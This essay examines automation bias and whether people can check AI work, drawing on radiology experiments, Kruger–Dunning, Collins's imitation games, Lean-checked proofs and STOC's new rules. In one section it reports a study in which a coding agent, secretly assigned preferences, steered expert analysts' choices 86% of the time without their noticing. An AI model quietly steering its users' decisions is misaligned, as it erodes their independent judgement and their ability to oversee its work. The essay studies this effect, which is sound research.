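People who see a figure before making their own estimate tend to give one close to it. Suppose an agent predicts that a project will take 12 weeks. A manager who would otherwise have said 20 may start from 12, adjust upwards and stop at 15. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) recounts that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974.

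Experience does not seem to prevent anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the prices swayed them as much as they did undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

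An AI's suggestion can also make reviewers search less for evidence against it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the median radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram showed no cancer. Radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they had less chance to apply their expertise. An agent's statement that it checked everything and found no problems could have the same effect on a reviewer of code or accounts.

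The third influence is authority, which researchers can isolate by changing only the label on a suggestion. An experiment reported in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026 did this with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. When the teachers saw a score that was too harsh, their own marks were 22% further from a fair mark if the label attributed the score to an AI. This shows that the label can sway people who mark work for a living, but all the participants were teachers, so the experiment can't show whether novices would be swayed more or less.

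Authority can also change what experts do without changing what they believe. In a study of brain scans described below, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. One reader added that an AI's finding unsettles the doctors who order scans, and that these doctors expect radiologists to justify disagreeing with it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), making users feel accountable for their own decisions is one way to reduce automation bias. But accountability could make the problem worse if people have to answer for overruling the AI and not for following it.

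### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers the clearest comparison of experience levels. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

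| Readers | Rated correctly beside a correct suggestion | Rated correctly beside a wrong suggestion | d′ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its readers only on such cases could not tell which of them would cope when the AI was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the very experienced readers had more than 15 years' experience on average.

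The d′ values, calculated from the published averages, help to show whether the experienced readers were better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones or just rejected more suggestions overall. A wrong rating given beside a correct suggestion counts as a false alarm, because the reader has rejected good advice. Readers at every level did this about equally often, between 18% and 20% of the time. The very experienced readers therefore did better with wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the correct ones, so their expertise did protect them. The d′ values are minimums because a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating is counted as having missed the error.

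Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the radiologists performed without suggestions. Their figures therefore can't show how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from correct ones raising it.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked something that was not an aneurysm, most often a harmless loop in a vessel. The next table shows how often the radiologists were certain that these false findings were not aneurysms, and how many of the real aneurysms they found.

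| Readers | Certain a false finding was harmless, without AI | With AI | Real aneurysms found, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% | 94% | 97% |

Without the AI, all three groups of readers dismissed the false findings about equally often. The very experienced readers did better than the inexperienced ones only when the software had marked these harmless spots, because the marks swayed only the inexperienced readers. Inexperienced readers recommended 21 further MRI scans for the false findings with the AI and nine without it. Very experienced readers recommended six with the AI and eight without.

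Each level had only three readers, so these results could reflect a few individuals. Each percentage in the first two columns is based on 30 ratings from the same three people judging the same spots.

Still, the contrast with mammography is large, and the kind of suggestion may explain it. The aneurysm software pointed to a particular place, and a specialist who knows what vessel loops look like could examine it and tell whether the software was right. A BI-RADS rating is a graded judgement, so a suggestion can sway it more easily. If so, experts should be better at rejecting an agent's wrong suggestion when it says that a particular line of code is unsafe than when it rates a whole program seven out of ten for security.

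The software's errors in this experiment were also of a kind that readers tend to double-check. Many readers assumed the developers had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. All groups read faster with the AI, the very experienced by 23%. The mammography study with missed cancers suggests that this trust would be harmful if the software did overlook something, although that study gives no results by experience level.

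Some evidence suggests that computer aids hurt the best readers most. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. This may partly reflect chance. If researchers choose the top performers by their unaided scores, some will have been lucky, and their scores will tend to fall the next time, with or without the aid.

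### When people judge first and then see the AI's answer

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants first judged X-rays of arms and hands on their own. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, and it gave one wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

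| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| Said the AI's diagnosis changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |

The radiographers changed their minds less often, but they gained at least as much from correct advice and lost about half as much from wrong advice. We would expect this pattern if expertise protects against wrong suggestions, but the evidence is weak. The difference in how often people switched was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Each participant saw only three examinations, and more than 40% did the study on a phone.

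The AI's wrong suggestions misled participants on cases they found relatively easy. Before seeing any advice, participants judged 62% of images correctly in the examinations the AI got wrong and 49% in those it got right. This supports the worry that AI errors occur where reviewers have little reason to expect them.

### Experts who reject correct advice

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), four experts and 18 less specialised doctors assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus with and without an AI. The condition is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. The researchers emphasise that in 16% of decisions, doctors rejected the AI's correct advice and made a wrong diagnosis. Their published counts also allow a comparison of what experts and non-experts did in the same situation.

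| Decision without AI | AI's suggestion | Change with AI | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Became wrong | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Wrong | Right | Became right | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right | Right | Became wrong | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |

The first row shows no sign that expertise was protective, since experts abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one as often as non-experts did. However, 18 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The second row suggests that experts made less use of correct advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

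Roser and colleagues highlight the third row, where the groups' results differed by a statistically significant amount. They interpret the difference as possible algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a machine's advice. But the result is based on only five decisions by four experts. In those cases the AI agreed with the diagnosis the experts gave without its help, so they may have judged the same video differently on two occasions.

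Whether it makes sense to hold out against an AI depends on who is more often right. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *a*, the reviewer alone is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one that is right is:

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)]

In this study the AI was right in 85% of decisions and the doctors alone in 69%. With those rates, the formula predicts that the AI would be right in 72% of disagreements. It was right in 240 of 310, or 77%, but the doctors switched to its answer in only 34% of disagreements. Experts kept their own answers more often than non-experts, even though the AI was right about as often when it disagreed with experts (76%) as with non-experts (78%). With the AI's help, non-experts' accuracy rose from 68% to 75% and experts' from 71% to 74%.

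Doctors who always followed the AI would therefore have done better than either group. Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust would have produced about 16% more correct assessments. That figure leaves out the 5% of decisions in which doctors were right and the AI was wrong, so the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points. In interviews, doctors often could not say why they had rejected the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Such hunches carry some information when an expert glances at a mammogram, but here they seem to have been poor reasons to overrule a fairly accurate system.

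Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for this kind of failure in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment with professional radiologists, seeing an AI's predictions did not improve performance on average, whereas information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same images.

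The second mistake can make people too confident when the AI agrees with them. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at three to one, and the AI also gives three to one. If the two estimates rested on independent evidence, and disease and health had been equally likely beforehand, the combined odds would be nine to one. If both rest only on the same shadow, the odds are still three to one. So a radiologist can give the AI too little weight when it disagrees and too much when it agrees. Experts in other fields may use advice poorly too. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, teaching experts often left their own ratings unchanged even when the AI's score was more accurate.

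*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors worked through diagnostic problems with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Doctors with access to the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

Which failure does more damage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Experiments on automation bias include many wrong suggestions so that researchers can study them. In the mammography experiment, 12 out of 40 were wrong. In everyday use, a good system is wrong much less often. Sánchez also reports a randomized trial with more than 105,000 women in Sweden, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The evidence that wrong suggestions harm doctors' performance comes from single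 studies or studies with limited designs. Radiologists can evidently be misled by an AI and still find more cancers with it overall.

### Following an agent when neither option is wrong

Many of an agent's suggestions are choices between reasonable options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts defer to an agent on such choices. They asked 50 analysts who practice causal inference (working out from data what effect something had) to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysts had to estimate how much a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service for its members raised productivity, and recommend whether to extend or end the service.

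On the way to the recommendation, each analyst had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
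| Which farms to cover | Only those that joined | All members |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By how much each produces |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. Its instructions were to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference, and none guessed.

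They chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. One way to understand this figure is to suppose that the agent settled a share *f* of the decisions, and that in the rest the analysts' own choice matched the agent's half the time:

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

On that reading, a coin flip settled nearly three-quarters of the decisions. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so most decisions did not involve an expert giving up a firm view. But when the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. KIberblick recommends writing down one's own preference before asking an agent. This may reduce anchoring, but the switching rate among analysts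 who already had a view suggests that it offers limited protection.

Both options were defensible each time, so the trial measured deference rather than missed errors. Relying on a competent adviser is often sensible when two methods seem equally good. The trial doesn't show that the same experts would have accepted a real mistake, such as the label leakage that most of the experts missed in the study by Ma and colleagues.

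Each choice could still change the estimated productivity gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the cooperative's board wanted a gain of only about 3% to 4%. The agent's assigned preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A reviewer who looked only for errors in such an analysis would find none, even though a different coin flip might have reversed the recommendation.

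The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated an argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The estate agents had similarly denied that the listing price swayed them. The analysts may not have been deceiving themselves, since someone persuaded by a good argument can honestly give it as their reason, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a manager could not have told from these explanations how much independent judgement had gone into the work.

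IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, and nearly all of them followed the agent most of the time, so it could have detected only a large difference. Everyone had passed a test of causal inference, so there were no real novices, although nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. There were also no specialists in farming. An agricultural economist who already had firm reasons to prefer one measure of productivity might have been harder to sway.

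An agent instructed to favour one side may also be more persuasive than an ordinary one. But ordinary agents also favour some options. With no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If several analysts use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their conclusions are not independent, just as a radiologist's and an AI's readings of the same shadow are not independent.

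Working with the agent may have had benefits that the 86% figure doesn't capture. Eleven other recruits chose to work without AI, and IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The groups may have differed in other ways because people chose whether to use AI, and 55% of 11 people is only six. Still, the tool could plausibly reduce ordinary mistakes while taking over choices that the expert was supposed to make.

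### Attitudes to AI

A reviewer's attitude to AI may matter as much as their experience. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptical people detected errors more reliably and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. People also accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, presumably because objecting took more work.

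Demographic factors are not the same as expertise, so this result doesn't show that attitude matters more than knowledge of the task. Scepticism might also just make reviewers more likely to object to any suggestion, right or wrong. That raises accuracy when many suggestions are wrong but lowers it when nearly all are right, as with the doctors who rejected good advice about Barrett's oesophagus.

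The effects of experience and trust in AI are hard to separate, because less experienced people tend to trust AI more. While using the AI, the student radiographers rated their trust in it at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and the qualified radiographers rated theirs at 3.0. The students' greater readiness to switch could have come from knowing less, trusting the AI more, or both. To separate them, researchers would need to compare experts and novices who trust AI equally, and give each group correct and wrong suggestions.

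## Whether checking work is a different skill from doing it

Most experiments on reviewing group people by their experience doing a task, then test how well they check it. This uses production skill, the ability to do a task, as a stand-in for verification skill. Researchers disagree about how good a stand-in it is. Some think checking takes the same knowledge as doing, so people who can't do a task can't judge it either. Others think checking is easier, and that people can learn it without learning to do the work. Checking may also be partly a separate skill, which even good practitioners may lack. If so, a company's best programmer may not be the best person to review an agent's code.

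### The case that both need the same knowledge

The best-known argument that checking work takes the same knowledge as doing it comes from psychology. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) illustrates the argument with grammar. People need to know the rules both to write a grammatical sentence and to see when a sentence breaks one.

In one study, 84 students took a grammar test of 20 questions. For each question, they decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. A few weeks later, the students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters came back to grade five other students' tests. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students' grades. On average, the weak students misjudged each test by about 3.5 questions and the strong students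 by about 1.8.

The five tests covered the whole range of scores, so the weak students had seen better answers than their own. When they looked at their own tests again, they rated themselves no lower than before. The strong students learned from the comparison and raised their estimates of where they ranked. If the same holds for agents' work, a novice who sees a better version of a report may still not realise what was wrong with the first.

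In another experiment, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles. A typical puzzle showed cards marked A, 7, B and 4 and asked which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4. The lowest-scoring quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students then had a ten-minute lesson on such puzzles, and everyone marked their own answers right or wrong. In the lowest-scoring quarter, students who had the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who did not.

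Nearly all these answers were wrong, so a student who marked everything wrong would have done just as well. But the lesson doesn't seem to have made students doubt everything, because the best students, whose answers were all correct, marked 9.9 accurately after it.

Most criticism of this work doesn't concern the grading results. For example, an article in Scientific American argues that comparing percentile ranks greatly exaggerates how much weak students overrate themselves. A more relevant problem is that doing and checking hardly differ in these tasks. The grammar test already asked students to judge whether phrases were correct, and anyone who can solve the card puzzle can compare an answer with their own. So the experiments support the claim that checking requires relevant knowledge, but they can't show whether it requires everything needed to produce a long piece of work.

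Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, writes that when social scientists let agents carry out whole studies, "verification requires the same expertise as production." Zhang thinks reviewers need practice as well as knowledge. On this view, a researcher who has never sorted interview transcripts into themes by hand can't judge whether an agent found the right themes. Zhang argues for this but did not test it.

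One of Zhang's own examples, difference-in-differences, suggests that knowledge may sometimes be enough to catch an error. This method compares how much an affected group changed with how much an unaffected group changed. Suppose incomes rise by 9% in a town with a new factory and by 4% in the next town. The method attributes the extra five percentage points to the factory, on the assumption that incomes in both towns would otherwise have grown equally. But if incomes in the first town were already growing three points faster every year, the factory's effect is closer to two points. A reviewer who knows about this assumption can ask to see data from earlier years without ever having run such an analysis, though practice may well make people more likely to remember to ask.

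### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The clearest support for the opposing view comes from computing. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If they tried the prime numbers in order, they would find the answer on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how to find factors. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly.

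Some delegated work is easier to check than to do. If an agent proposes an exam timetable, anyone can check that no student has two exams at once. But whether a check is quick depends on what the agent claims. A traveller can easily confirm that a flight exists at the price an agent quotes, but to confirm that no cheaper flight exists, the traveller would have to repeat the search. "This program is secure" and "this report leaves out nothing important" are similarly hard to confirm, because no single example can establish them, although one can refute them.

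Reviewers often fall back on trying some cases. If a program goes wrong on a fraction *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests expose the fault is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A test can be easy to run but take expertise to choose. A hundred random tests would have only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that affects one input in 1,000. A reviewer who knows which input is risky, as with the refunds in the billing program, needs only one test.

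*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on the experience of building Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that measures how well agents use a computer's command line. Each task needs a program that accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, and Bercovich considers writing this program the hard part. Task authors often build it around their own solution, so it rejects others that are just as good. A good test lets people who couldn't have written it check work, but someone first has to know what a correct result can look like.

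### Judging a field without working in it

Where no easy test exists, people might still learn to judge work without learning to do it. The sociologist Harry Collins began studying physicists who search for gravitational waves in 1972. From the mid-1990s, he spent about ten years going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics with them over meals, but he never learned to do their calculations or help build their instruments. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the understanding people gain by taking part in a field's conversations, and "contributory expertise" for the ability to do the field's work. This fits Collins's broader view, in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, that people acquire expertise by becoming part of an expert community.

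Collins tests for interactional expertise with imitation games, in which someone from outside a group answers questions as if they belonged to it. Blind people who pretend to be sighted do much better at this than sighted people who pretend to be blind, because blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk. In the first game about gravitational waves, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins. Seven could not tell, and two chose the wrong person.

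*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second game that also tested how well people judge answers. Specialists, other physicists, social scientists and Collins each answered eight new questions. Several groups then marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows the average marks out of 32.

| Who marked | Answers by specialists | By other physicists | By social scientists | By Collins |
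|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists in gravitational waves | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two physicists from other fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Collins rated the specialists' answers ten points higher than the other physicists', and the specialists themselves rated them eight points higher. The two physicists from other fields rated them only four points higher, and one of the two marked almost at random. The social scientists who did not know Collins's work rated everyone about the same. Knowing the field evidently mattered more than knowing physics, and Collins had acquired that knowledge without practising in the field.

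The game involved very few people, and its questions called for explanations in words. Collins probably could not have found a mistake in a long calculation. Collins also wrongly marked down the specialists' answers about why a detector should go underground, because the field had changed its view as Collins's contact with it lessened. A practising physicist would be less likely to raise such false alarms. Collins needed years of immersion to judge this well, so the example is little help to someone who needs to review an agent's work soon.

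Some of what Collins learned was about the physicists themselves. In 1996, a physicist published a paper that looked respectable, but Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it because the author's earlier claims had destroyed his credibility. Judging work by its author's reputation is a sensible way to save time with humans, but it helps less with an agent, which may produce both sound and unsound work in the same afternoon.

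### What mathematicians and students see in a proof

Good practitioners can also miss faults in work they know how to do. When people in the experiment by Ma and colleagues reviewed documents without AI, even the experts didn't mention the near-zero correlations. One reason to expect this is that writers know why each step follows from the one before and often leave the reason out. Readers have to notice the gap, work out the missing reason and decide whether it holds.

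Researchers have studied whether checking work is a different skill from doing it most closely in mathematics. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, describes an earlier study in which Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments, each presented as a proof of the same theorem. Without help, the students did no better than chance at telling which were valid. Inglis and Alcock then tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged these four arguments and two others.

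Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. The fifth line of one nine-line argument stated that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Every mathematician rejected the argument, but only 55% of the students did. The counterexample is easy to follow, but a reader has to think of looking for one.

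The two groups took about the same time overall but read differently. Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians, who spent more time on the words that carry the logic. Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the nine-line argument, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked back to the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did this about 15 more times for steps that needed an unstated reason than for steps that did not, while students did it five more times.

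Since the students also looked back more where a reason was missing, they may have recognised the gaps but put less effort into filling them. That would make checking partly a matter of habit. But mathematicians also know more mathematics and are better at writing proofs, so the comparison can't separate habit from knowledge. To do that, researchers would need to test whether, among people equally good at proving theorems, some are much better at checking.

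Experts may not be able to describe accurately how they check work. In earlier interviews, mathematicians said they first skim a proof to get the overall picture. One mathematician in the eye-tracking experiment said the same afterwards, but her eye movements did not show an initial skim. On average, the mathematicians in the experiment were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. The arguments were short, so mathematicians may read research papers differently.

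### Why mathematicians disagree

Mathematicians can disagree about whether even short proofs are valid, which suggests that doing mathematics isn't enough to make someone a reliable checker. Selden and Selden thought mathematicians agreed about such proofs but had not tested this. When Weber (2008) gave the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, they all agreed on only two. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected an argument that Selden and Selden had considered a proof. Another argument split the 12 evenly, so two of them picked at random would disagree about it 55% of the time.

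Some of the mathematicians may have missed faults that others saw, but they may also have applied different standards. The argument on which they split evenly relied on properties of the number *e* without defining its terms. One mathematician thought it was probably valid but worried about the hidden assumptions. Two people can understand an argument equally well and still disagree about whether such a gap is acceptable.

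Larger studies suggest that differing standards explain a good part of the disagreement. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about one argument in undergraduate calculus, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians agreed strongly about typical proofs but were divided over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They knew that colleagues might see these two differently. The disagreements show that a reviewer and an author can both be competent and still need to settle what counts as correct, but they are weak evidence that good mathematicians lack the skill of checking.

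### Finding a fault and vouching for the whole

Reviewing benchmark tasks is a clearer example of a separate skill. Bercovich reports that specialists in a subject are very good at finding problems in a proposed task but can rarely certify that the task is correct. Certifying it requires anticipating the many legitimate ways an agent could reach the answer, as well as the ways it could cheat. A chemist, for example, may never have had a reason to think about either.

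Certifying that work is correct is harder than finding a fault in it, because one fault is enough to reject the work, but a reviewer who approves it has to rule out every fault. Suppose ten kinds of fault are possible, each with an independent 5% chance of being present. The chance of at least one is about 40%. If a specialist who can reliably recognise eight of the ten kinds finds none of them, that chance falls to about 10%. The remaining risk comes from the other two kinds, which the specialist may not know exist.

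Bercovich still thinks reviewers need subject knowledge. In an earlier round of Terminal Bench, the organisers assigned reviewers at random. These reviewers had built tasks themselves and could tidy up other people's, but they could not rescue a task whose underlying idea was broken. Technical-sounding work can also fool reviewers from outside the field. Bercovich now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have made one before. This is one practitioner's judgement, though it draws on a project whose contributors spent thousands of hours building and reviewing tasks. It suggests that being able to do the work is often necessary for reviewing it well, but not sufficient.

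### Proofs that a computer has checked

By late 2026, AI was producing mathematics faster than people could read it, and mathematicians were increasingly using software to check proofs line by line. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) is about finding the shortest routes through a network. Two OpenAI models helped develop some of its proofs, and the paper's authors released versions of its shortest-path results for the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, so nobody has to search an accepted proof for false steps.

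People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose an agent writes a sorting program and proves in Lean that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. The agent should also have proved that the output contains the same items as the input, but Lean checks only that the proof is correct, so it cannot detect that the statement is incomplete.

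This leaves much less to read, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands. But the reader needs to know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition, and also needs to know Lean's conventions. In its main mathematical library, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a mathematician expects. Many excellent mathematicians have not learned to read such statements, so this part of checking is a separate skill from doing mathematics.

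### An AI's idea in experts' hands

In another result from November 2026, experts checked a method they had not been able to find themselves. The cheapest set of cable links that connects a group of towns is called a minimum spanning tree. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Khanna, Putterman and Song, presents a way to find one that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

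Any single answer from this method is easy to check. For each unused link, the reviewer looks at the route the chosen links provide between the same two towns. If the unused link costs less than some link on that route, swapping the two would save money. If no such swap exists, the network is as cheap as possible. Suppose the chosen links run from A to B for 3, from B to C for 4 and from C to D for 2. An unused link from B to D for 5 would save nothing, because both links on the existing route cost less. If it cost 3, it could replace the link from B to C and save 1. Computer scientists have long known how to do this check in time proportional to the network's size, and *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites work on it alongside the new method.

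The paper claims that the method works on every network and never takes too long. No number of correct answers could prove that, so its authors had to check the argument itself. If "the same expertise" means the ability to have produced the result, their success is evidence against Zhang's claim. But they are specialists in such problems, so the example gives no reason to think that an outsider could have checked the proof. They also simplified the argument, which partly meant redoing it, and this may be how they became confident that it was right.

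### Authors who have to explain their work

Not everyone who submits an AI's mathematics can check it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI making it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The organisers feared that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. They also expected far more submissions than the roughly 800 received in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

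STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five papers and requires authors to be named and to disclose any substantial use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the talk, but a human author has to present it and be visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take about 700 hours in total, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

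The rule tests whether authors understand their work, separately from whether they have produced a correct proof. That seems reasonable now that an author can have a proof without understanding it. But explaining a proof is different from checking it. Collins could explain gravitational-wave physics well enough to pass for a physicist without being able to do a calculation, and an author might give a fluent talk about a proof that contains a mistake. A recorded talk is also an easier test than Collins's, because nobody can interrupt it with a question. The instructions don't let the video replace the written proof, so reviewers still have to decide from the paper whether the result is correct.

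## Why novices gain most from delegation and can check it least

People who do a task badly often have the most room to improve by delegating it to an agent, but they usually know too little to check the result. For example, an author who could never have proved a theorem gains more from an AI's proof than a specialist who might have found one, but the specialist is better able to tell whether the proof is correct. Both can be true because a novice's gain depends on how badly they would have done alone, while the errors that remain depend on how many the agent makes and how many the novice catches.

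### Large gains and many remaining errors

Suppose an agent gets a task wrong 20% of the time, and reviewers fix every error they catch. If *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* the reviewer's catch rate, the share of delivered work that contains an error is:

errors delivered = e × (1 − c)

For a novice who catches 20% of the agent's errors and an expert who catches 70%, this gives:

Novice: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16

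Expert: 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06

The table compares these results with what each person would produce alone. The last column covers a task that is no harder for people but that the agent gets wrong 80% of the time.

| | Errors when working alone | Errors delivered, agent wrong 20% of the time | Errors delivered, agent wrong 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 16% | 64% |
| Expert | 10% | 6% | 24% |

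With the good agent, the novice's error rate falls by 44 percentage points and the expert's by only 4. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 10, but the novice still delivers nearly three times as many errors as the expert.

With the bad agent, both the novice and the expert would do better alone. The expert loses more by delegating (14 points against four), but can avoid that loss by doing the task by hand. Delegation reduces the novice's errors unless the agent is wrong more than 75% of the time (0.6 / 0.8), and the expert's unless it is wrong more than about 33% of the time (0.1 / 0.3).

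People have to judge how often the agent is wrong to know which side of the limit they are on, but they see only the errors they catch. The expert notices errors in 56% of the bad agent's work and would probably soon stop using it. The novice notices errors in only 16% of that work, so the bad agent seems to be right 84% of the time. It looks about as reliable to the novice as the good agent does to the expert, who notices errors in 14% of the good agent's work.

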